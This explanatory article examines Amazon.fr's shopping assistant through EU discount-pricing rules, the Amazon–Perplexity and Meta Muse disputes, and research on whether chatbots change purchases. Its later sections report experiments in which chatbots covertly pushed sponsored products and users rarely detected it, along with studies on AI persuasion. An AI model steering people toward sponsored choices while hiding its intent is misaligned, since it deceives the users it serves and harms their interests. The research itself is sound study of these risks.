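Since May 28, 2022, EU law has required shops that announce a price reduction to state the earlier price, which must normally be the lowest they charged in the 30 days before the reduction. The rule is in Article 6a of the Price Indication Directive, and France put it into Article L112-1-1 of its Consumer Code, which applies to both online and physical shops. A marketplace seller must use its own earlier price, not a higher one that Amazon charged for the same product.

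Some retailers read the rule as requiring only that they print the 30-day low somewhere in the advertisement. Aldi Süd, a German supermarket chain, printed that figure in a brochure for bananas and pineapples but calculated a percentage reduction from its most recent price, which was higher. A consumer organisation sued. On September 26, 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that shops must calculate the percentage from the 30-day low. Slogans that present a price as a bargain, such as "price highlight", must also be based on that low. Otherwise a shop could print a large percentage in bold type and put the smaller reduction underneath.

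Take headphones whose highest price was €100. Their lowest price in the past 30 days was €70, their lowest in the past year was €55, and the shop now sells them for €60.

| €60 compared with | Difference |
|---|---|
| The past high of €100 | 40% lower |
| The 30-day low of €70 | 14% lower |
| The year's low of €55 | 9% higher |

All three percentages are correct, but under the normal rule the shop can advertise only the 14%. €60 still isn't the best price of the year, because the headphones cost €55 a few months earlier. If they cost €55 in every major sale, a customer who waits may well see that price again, but if they reached it for only a single day in July, €60 is probably good enough.

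The rule has a significant gap because it covers only the previous 30 days. Suppose the shop sells the headphones for €55 in September, raises the price to €100 in early October and keeps it there until Black Friday. The 30-day low is then €100, so the shop can lawfully advertise €60 as a 40% reduction. It could do this several times a year, even if few customers ever pay €100. A one-year price history would reveal this pattern, so it is more useful for this purpose than the legally required 30-day low.

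The directive lets countries make separate rules for goods that spoil quickly, and France exempts perishable products from the 30-day calculation. The directive also lets countries allow a shorter period for goods that have been on the market for less than 30 days.

The exception for successive reductions matters more on Black Friday. If a shop lowers a price in steps during one campaign, it can keep comparing with the price before the first step. For example, a shop that cuts the headphones from €100 to €80 on November 20 and to €60 a week later can then advertise 40% off, even though the lowest price in the previous 30 days was €80. In the earlier example, the 40% claim could be lawful if the €70 price was a first step in the same campaign.

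The rule covers a shop's own earlier prices. A comparison with another retailer's price, or with a manufacturer's recommended price, falls under the general ban on misleading advertising, provided the shop makes the comparison clear and doesn't present it as a cut in its own price. Recommended prices are a poor guide to savings if hardly any shop charges them. Amazon sets both the recommended price and the selling price of its own devices, so the comparison is even less useful to the customer.

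### Le Recul's Black Friday check

On November 28, 2026, the day after Black Friday, Le Recul checked five products that Amazon.fr sold and shipped itself. They were Apple's AirPods Pro 3, a JBL Flip 7 speaker and three Amazon devices, the Echo Dot, Kindle Paperwhite and Fire TV Stick 4K Plus. Le Recul noted Amazon's price, the advertised reduction and the 30-day low on each product page. It took past prices from camelcamelcamel and checked other shops' prices that day.

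Two of the five products were cheaper elsewhere, two cost the same, and one was clearly cheaper on Amazon. Amazon had also charged less for four of them at some point in the previous 12 months. The lowest price in a year is a demanding standard, since it may have lasted only an afternoon, but the assistant's price history can show it.

This check by Le Recul, a small site, is only an illustration, because five products on one day are too few to estimate a rate for the whole store. Even in a random sample, two out of five would be consistent with anywhere from about 5% to 85% of products being cheaper elsewhere. This sample wasn't random, because three of the products were Amazon's own devices. Le Recul also didn't ask the assistant about any of the five. It checked Amazon's prices and inferred what an assistant limited to Amazon could miss.

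Its most striking finding is that Amazon calculated the advertised reduction on each of the three Amazon devices from the highest price since camelcamelcamel began tracking the product. This doesn't necessarily breach the 30-day rule. If Amazon charged that highest price throughout the previous 30 days, it was also the 30-day low. The percentage could instead have referred to a recommended price, or the successive-reductions exception might have applied. The finding is better evidence that a customer should check the year's prices than that Amazon broke the law.

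In July 2025 France's consumer authority, the DGCCRF, announced a €40 million fine for the company that ran the fashion retailer Shein's French sales. Of the advertised reductions it checked, 57% involved no price cut, 19% were smaller than advertised, and 11% were price increases. These figures describe Shein's advertising in 2022 and 2023 and can't be applied to Amazon, but they show that misleading discounts can be very common in a large online shop even when the 30-day rule is in force.

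Investigators could check Amazon.fr in a similar way by recording the prices of a broad selection of products every day for a year, then comparing the Black Friday prices with those of other shops, including delivery charges. To test the assistant as well, they would have to ask it whether each offer was good and compare its answers with their records.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A customer could ask another company's assistant to compare Amazon with other shops. To do this on its own, the assistant has to read Amazon's pages. In the United States, Amazon has tried to keep two products that can read them off its site.

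Comet is a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Its assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and start a purchase. In a letter to Perplexity dated October 31, 2025, Amazon complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. Amazon also said that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security. It accused Perplexity of deliberately preventing Amazon from recognising the agent, and said this made security risks harder to manage.

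Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and its efforts to sell customers more. Perplexity later told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

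On March 9, 2026, a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The judge relied on an earlier appeals court ruling about Power Ventures, a company that collected people's social media accounts in one place. That court held that users' permission wasn't enough for Power Ventures to keep accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, and Amazon had likewise told Perplexity to stop.

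The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, soon paused the order, the legal news service Law360 reported on March 17. Perplexity argued that the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by Comet's users, not by the company, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The appeals court largely accepted that argument on August 4 and lifted the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. The hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges considered Comet's assistant a tool, not a person, however advanced it is. The customer therefore accesses Amazon, using the tool on their own computer, and Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed it. The Californian claim failed for much the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's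 reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using an agent.

The court also considered the effect on shoppers, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

It was the first time the court had decided this question about AI agents, according to *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The judges ruled only on "access" under the hacking laws and on the evidence before them, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for Comet's actions on other grounds. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, pointed out that if customers are the ones accessing the store, Amazon might have a claim against them.

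Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt and left the August decision in place. No later ruling appears to be public as of early December 2026.

The lawsuit continues in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. This could matter because the judges assumed in their August decision that customers reached Amazon through their own computers. If Perplexity's servers did more of the work than the judges understood, Amazon could argue that Perplexity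 itself was accessing the store.

### Amazon's block on Meta's Muse

Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from Amazon.com without waiting for a court ruling. The block began on the evening of September 20, 2026, after Meta declined to remove the store from Muse. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. In *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) sees the dispute as part of a wider contest over who controls the customer relationship when an agent does the buying.

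According to Constantin, Amazon objected that Meta had never told it Muse would access its store, that the agent didn't identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and save customers' login details. Amazon also accused Muse of copying account data and bypassing the store's personalisation, so that customers saw products chosen without regard to their history. It compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

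When Meta launched Muse, it addressed the security concern by saying that the assistant "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it can use details from secure storage without seeing them. Meta didn't respond to press requests for comment on the block, so its answer to Amazon's other complaints isn't known.

Amazon's security argument is serious. An agent inside someone's account can spend money and see their address and past orders, and a shop can watch for suspicious behaviour more easily if agents identify themselves. But these concerns justify requiring identification and secure logins, which Amazon could do without excluding agents altogether. The complaint about personalisation is weaker from the customer's point of view, since someone who wants the lowest price may be happy for an agent to ignore their past purchases.

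The restaurant comparison is somewhat persuasive too, because shops normally choose their business partners. It fits less well if an agent is just a tool that customers use to visit a shop, which is how the appeals court saw Comet. Amazon's principle would also apply to its own Buy for Me agent, which places orders on other shops' websites.

According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI. If it does, customers of the largest AI companies may have to check Amazon's price themselves. Even without the block, Muse or Comet might not find them the best price, because an outside assistant can miss a shop, misread a delivery charge or favour a retailer that pays its maker.

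The American decisions don't determine what Amazon can do in France, where a court would apply French and EU law and the terms of Amazon.fr. The reports on Muse also don't establish whether Amazon has blocked it from the French store. French customers can still use Amazon's assistant to choose a model and see its price over the past year, then look up the same model on a price comparison site such as idealo. For an expensive purchase, this second search is worth the few minutes it takes because it covers shops the assistant leaves out.

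## Whether shopping assistants change what people buy

Some customers will skip that second search and buy what the assistant suggests. Amazon has published several figures showing that people who use its assistant buy more than people who don't. However, customers choose whether to use it, so the figures can't show that the assistant caused the difference. Randomised experiments can show whether an assistant changes what people buy, and the largest published ones come from another company's store.

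### Usage and sales figures

Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, reports that more than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the 12 months before Amazon's results of October 29, 2026. Amazon had counted 250 million Rufus users by October 2025 and more than 300 million for all of that year. By September 2026, it put the total for the previous 12 months at over 350 million. These are worldwide totals from before the French launch, so they may include French customers who used Rufus but none who used Alexa pour vos Achats.

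Someone who asked one question in a year adds as much to the user count as someone who uses the assistant every day. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported that active users had almost doubled in a year while interactions had grown more than fivefold, so the average active user was interacting about two and a half times as often as a year earlier. Some of this growth may come from the assistant's new position in the American search bar.

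Amazon has also estimated how much the assistant adds to its sales. In October 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Rufus was on track to bring in over $10 billion in "incremental annualized sales", as reported in PYMNTS's *Jassy Bets Big on AI Agents as AWS Surges 22%*. Amazon (2026) raised the estimate to nearly $12 billion in February and doesn't appear to have given a newer dollar figure. Both estimates count only purchases that customers wouldn't have made without Rufus. Amazon scaled them up from some period to a full year, so it may not have taken in the whole amount in 2025.

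The $12 billion is about $40 for each of the 300 million users. It is also about 2% of Amazon's 2025 net sales outside its cloud business, which were $588 billion. The percentage is rough because the $12 billion may include the full price of products that other companies sell in Amazon's store, while net sales include only Amazon's fees on those sales.

Amazon doesn't explain in its results how it separated incremental sales from the rest. If it hid Rufus from a random group of customers and measured how much less they bought, the estimate could be very accurate. If it counted purchases people made soon after a chat, the total would include many they would have made anyway.

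### Why the 60% figure doesn't prove an effect

In late 2025, Amazon wrote that customers who use Rufus while shopping are "over 60% more likely to make a purchase during that shopping trip", and it gave investors the same figure. The gap could come from a selection effect, in which people who choose to use Rufus were already more likely to buy, so the figure does not show that the assistant persuades people to buy.

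Suppose there are two types of shopper. Ready buyers have more or less decided to buy something and do so on 50% of their visits, while browsers buy on 10%. Suppose also that the assistant has no effect on anyone, but ready buyers are more likely to open it.

| | People who use the assistant | Other shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are ready buyers | 55% | 25% |
| Share who are browsers | 45% | 75% |
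| Share who buy something | 32% | 20% |

The 32% is 55% of 50% plus 45% of 10%, and the 20% comes from the same calculation for the other shoppers. Users are therefore 60% more likely to buy than other shoppers, even though the assistant has no effect on whether they buy. The same gap could appear even if the assistant discouraged purchases. If it cut its users' purchase rates by a tenth, to 45% and 9%, they would still be 60% more likely to buy as long as about 64% of them were ready buyers.

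These proportions are invented, but ready buyers might plausibly use the assistant more. Someone who asks it to reorder dog treats, for example, has already decided to buy them. Modern Retail (2026) reported in March that Alexa+ was designed for many kinds of shopping, from restocking groceries to more exploratory purchases, and the restocking would produce a high purchase rate whether or not the assistant persuaded anyone. Longer visits could also raise the purchase rate among assistant users, because a person who spends half an hour in the store has more time both to ask a question and to buy something than a person who checks one price and leaves.

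Selection could also mean that the assistant's effect is larger than 60%, because people who can't decide may be the most likely to ask for advice, and many of them will leave without buying. The figure is therefore compatible with a large effect, a small one or none.

Amazon could compare users with non-users who had similar order histories, which would remove some of the difference between the groups. But Amazon can't tell from an order history whether somebody intends to buy a kettle today. It could avoid this problem by hiding the assistant from a random half of its customers for a month, so that both halves contained about the same share of people already planning to buy. It would then have to compare everyone in each half, including people who had the assistant but didn't use it, because looking only at users would bring the selection effect back.

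### Why users place larger orders

In July 2026, Amazon reported that the average order in the United States was over 40% larger for people who used the assistant than for people who didn't. By October the difference was 50%, according to Constantin.

Selection could easily explain this too. Suppose small orders cost $20 and large ones $100. If half of users' orders are large, compared with a quarter of other customers' orders, users average $60 per order and other customers $40. Users would then spend 50% more per order even if the assistant had no effect on what they bought.

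People have more reason to seek advice about a $100 coffee machine than about a $20 pack of filters. Amazon encourages this by letting the assistant create what Digital Commerce 360 describes as a custom guide for big purchases. The rise from 40% to 50% in one quarter may only mean that more people considering expensive purchases had started to use the assistant.

In late 2025, Amazon said customers in the United States were saving an average of 20% per purchase with Auto Buy. This average covers only requests that ended in a purchase. It leaves out customers who waited six months for a price the product never reached. They saved nothing and may have paid more elsewhere in the meantime.

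### Randomised experiments in an online store

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best published evidence. It studies seven experiments at a large, unnamed online marketplace between September 2023 and June 2024. The marketplace lets people in more than 100 countries buy directly from manufacturers. It added generative AI to one part of its business at a time and randomly chose which customers or products got the new version, while keeping prices and everything else the same.

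The researchers had detailed sales data for five of the experiments. The conversion rate in the table is the share of customers who bought something or, for the advertisements, the share of products that sold at least once.

| Use of AI | What the comparison group got | Sample | Change in sales | Change in conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message that no service was available | 44,614 customers | +16.3% | +21.7% |
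| Interpreting searches | Basic translation | 1.8 million customers | +2.9% | +1.2% |
| Product descriptions | Existing descriptions, if any | 4.8 million customers | +2.1% | +1.3% |
| Marketing messages on phones | Messages written by staff | 13.7 million customers | +1.6%, not significant | +3.0% |
| Titles of Google ads | Sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products | −4.5%, not significant | −2.3%, not significant |

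The other two experiments were about customer service and payment disputes, so they reveal little about what people buy.

The chatbot is the most similar to Amazon's assistant. It answered questions at any hour and in any language about products the marketplace itself sold. Among customers who asked a question, 7.3% of those with the chatbot bought something, compared with about 6% of the comparison group. Average spending per customer rose from about $1.68 to $1.95. The true increase in sales could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 28%.

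A randomised experiment found that a chatbot can increase purchases, but the increase was about a third of Amazon's 60% gap. Even that may overstate the effect at Amazon, because customers in the comparison group asked for help and received an automatic refusal, which may have annoyed some of them into leaving. In further tests that addressed this problem, the chatbot did about as well as human staff. When it could pass difficult questions on to a person, customers spent 11.5% more than those served only by staff, although the evidence for that difference was weaker.

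The chatbot in the experiment dates from autumn 2023, and language models have improved a great deal since then. A current assistant that can compare products, remember which dishwasher a customer owns and fill a basket might have a larger effect. But Amazon's customers already have a good search engine and plenty of reviews, which leaves an assistant less to add. Because these differences could raise or lower the effect, the experiment doesn't provide an estimate for Amazon.fr.

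The smaller effects are relevant because Alexa pour vos Achats adds AI summaries to search results and product pages, as well as chatting with shoppers. In one of the experiments, AI wrote descriptions for about 45,000 products, and sales rose by 2.1%. The participants used the site in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese or Korean. But nearly half of the marketplace's own products had little or no text before, so any competent description would probably have helped. A summary may add much less to a page that already has a full description and hundreds of reviews.

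### More buyers, but not larger orders

In all the experiments where sales rose significantly, AI increased the number of buyers but didn't significantly change how much each one spent. With the chatbot, spending per buyer was 4.5% lower, with a margin of error from about 12% lower to about 3% higher. The 50% gap that Amazon reports for its American customers is far outside that range.

Spending per buyer is an imperfect measure, because a chatbot may bring in hesitant customers whose small orders lower the average. But those orders would have to hide an enormous increase in spending by other buyers. More likely, most of Amazon's 50% figure arises because people consult the assistant about expensive products.

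Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses of AI with positive results together added about $5 in sales per customer per year. Amazon's estimate for Rufus works out to about $40 per user. The two aren't directly comparable, since the marketplace in the experiments sells cheap goods and a typical buyer there spent only $10 to $30. The $5 is also an average over all customers, while the $40 covers only those who used Rufus. Still, the difference is large enough that it would help to know how Amazon made its estimate.

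Newer, less active and lower-spending customers responded most strongly to the AI. If the same is true in France, the assistant may have the least effect on the customers it has the most data on. A customer with fifteen years of orders at Amazon.fr will get more personal suggestions than a newcomer, but probably also knows how to find things without them.

### Whether the extra purchases were good ones

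A shop can increase its sales by helping people find what they need or by persuading them to buy things they don't need. The researchers checked returns and customer ratings for signs of unwanted purchases. Customers didn't return more products or leave worse ratings after any of the changes they could check. Returns fell by 3.9% with the AI descriptions, and there was some evidence that customers who had used the chatbot left better ratings.

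This evidence is reassuring but incomplete. Few people will return a $10 gadget to another country, even if they regret buying it. Customers also can't complain about missing a better product if they never saw it. The marketplace didn't share the conversations, so the researchers couldn't check whether the chatbot informed customers or flattered them into buying.

The experiments also lasted only one day to two months and covered a single marketplace. Some of the extra buyers may have bought a little earlier, or chosen this marketplace over another shop. Either would raise the marketplace's sales during the experiment without making people buy more overall.

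Two of the researchers worked as consultants for the company during the project, and a third was its employee. In their favour, they published the poor result for the Google ads, where AI titles attracted fewer views and clicks. But managers chose the most promising parts of the business to try AI in, so the average effect elsewhere may be smaller.

### Chatbots told to favour sponsored products

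Those experiments measured whether people bought more. An assistant could also change which product they buy, and that may matter more to a customer who was going to buy something anyway.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether shopping assistants change what people buy in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In two experiments, 2,012 participants chose an e-book to receive from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot tried to persuade people to take a sponsored book, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used the search engine with sponsored placements. The search engine figure is only slightly above the 20% expected if sponsorship made no difference.

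The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no better on average than the rest, and the chatbot's influence must explain the result. Most participants didn't notice this influence. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, fewer than 10% of people detected it. Adding a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

A possible reason is that a label doesn't counter the chatbot's argument for a product. A reader who sees "Sponsored" in search results can skip to the next book, whereas a chatbot may have just explained why this book suits their taste in crime novels. The label gives them a reason to be suspicious, but no competing explanation to weigh against the chatbot's.

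Labels may affect trust more than choices. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads in its answers, or labelled ones. Participants struggled to spot the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. A company that looked only at satisfaction scores could therefore conclude that hidden ads were an improvement.

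The book experiment shows what a chatbot can do when instructed to sell, but there is no public evidence that Amazon gives its assistant such instructions. Choosing a book to receive is also a much less serious decision than paying €600 for a washing machine, and people may resist more when spending their own money. Steering a reader towards one of many equally suitable books does little harm, whereas a sponsored washing machine could be more expensive or break down sooner than the alternatives.

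### Whether personal data makes a chatbot more persuasive

The evidence is mixed on whether access to a person's orders, searches and conversations makes an assistant better at persuading them, and the best-known studies are about politics.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate political and social questions online with either another person or GPT-4, one of OpenAI's language models. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without these facts, its advantage over humans was small enough to be due to chance.

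In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Personalising the arguments changed people's opinions by less than one additional percentage point. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models gave people a lot of information and tended to be less accurate.

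The second study deserves more weight on personalisation because it is over 80 times larger. The first divided 900 people among several conditions, so its estimates are imprecise. The studies also made different comparisons, one between a chatbot and human debaters and the other between versions of chatbots. Both are compatible with a small benefit from using personal facts.

Neither result applies directly to shopping. People often have firm political opinions, which a chatbot has to change. Someone who asks which of two toasters to buy usually has no opinion yet and wants one, so they may be easier to steer. Years of orders can also reveal much more about a customer than a few questionnaire answers, including what they like and how much they are willing to pay.

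In a political debate, a chatbot can use personal data to choose its arguments, but a shopping assistant can use it to choose the product. If the assistant remembers which phone a customer owns and suggests a case that fits, the customer is more likely to buy the case because it fits. Personalisation may therefore have more influence in a shop than in a debate, and it is often more useful to the customer. It also makes persuasion harder to recognise, because either a good match or a skilful sales pitch could explain the same purchase.

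Fang and colleagues' study of marketing messages comes closest to a test in a store. Staff had written about 2,000 different messages for millions of people, while AI produced nearly 2.7 million, which let the marketplace vary them much more between customers. The share of people who bought something rose by 3%, a small gain of about 48 extra buyers per million customers. Only about 40% of the AI group received AI messages, so the effect on those people was probably larger. The experiment changed both who wrote the messages and how varied they were, so it can't separate their effects.

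Amazon has also begun to use its assistant for notifications. Begeek's *Amazon veut qu’Alexa anticipe vos achats* (2026) describes a function called Update Me When, which alerts customers to things like a new book by a favourite author or a new range from a brand they like. Customers have to set up each alert themselves, but Begeek expects that Amazon may later suggest alerts or create them while people browse. That would be a significant change, because alerts that Amazon initiates may draw customers to products they weren't already interested in. It isn't clear whether French customers have the function.

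A proper test would randomly give half of customers an assistant that could use their data and the other half the same assistant without access to it. Comparing people who turn personalisation off with those who leave it on wouldn't be enough, because people who change their privacy settings probably already shop differently.

### Advertising in Amazon's assistant

Amazon earns a great deal from companies that pay for prominent placement in its store, so it has a commercial reason to put ads in the assistant too. It began doing so in the United States in autumn 2024, when it told advertisers that their products could appear in Rufus. Rufus could also write text for an ad based on the conversation, so a customer who asked about camping with small children might see a sponsored tent with a sentence about family trips.

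In November 2025 Amazon introduced sponsored prompts, which are questions shown with an ad, such as why a particular blender is good for smoothies. Amazon's AI writes them from the advertiser's product information, and a customer who taps one gets an answer about the product. These ads influence what customers ask. The answer to why a blender is good is likely to list its strengths, while asking which blender lasts longest might lead the customer to a competitor's product.

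The chatbot in the book experiment argued for sponsored books throughout the conversation, whereas Amazon sells a place in or near the answer and the rest of the answer may be unaffected. But when the same assistant writes both the advice and the text beside an ad, customers may find it harder to tell the two apart than in a list of search results.

Assistants from other companies could threaten Amazon's advertising business, because an AI agent can shop for a customer without looking at ads. Amazon's advertising revenue grew by 11% in the third quarter of 2026, after 26% in the second. Constantin reports that Jassy told analysts outside agents hadn't caused the slowdown. Jassy also said that few customers were shopping through them yet, because the experience was "still not great". The timing of Prime Day, which boosted the third quarter in 2025 but not in 2026, probably accounts for part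 of the slowdown. Even so, Amazon has an interest in customers using its own assistant, because it decides what they see there.

Ordinary search results on Amazon.fr contain ads marked "Sponsorisé". Amazon doesn't appear to have announced whether answers in Alexa pour vos Achats also contain ads. If they do, EU law requires Amazon to label them. Customers would learn from a label that a company had paid for the position, but not whether the answer left out a cheaper or better product. As a precaution, customers can ask the assistant to compare its suggestion with a rival product they have picked from the search results themselves.
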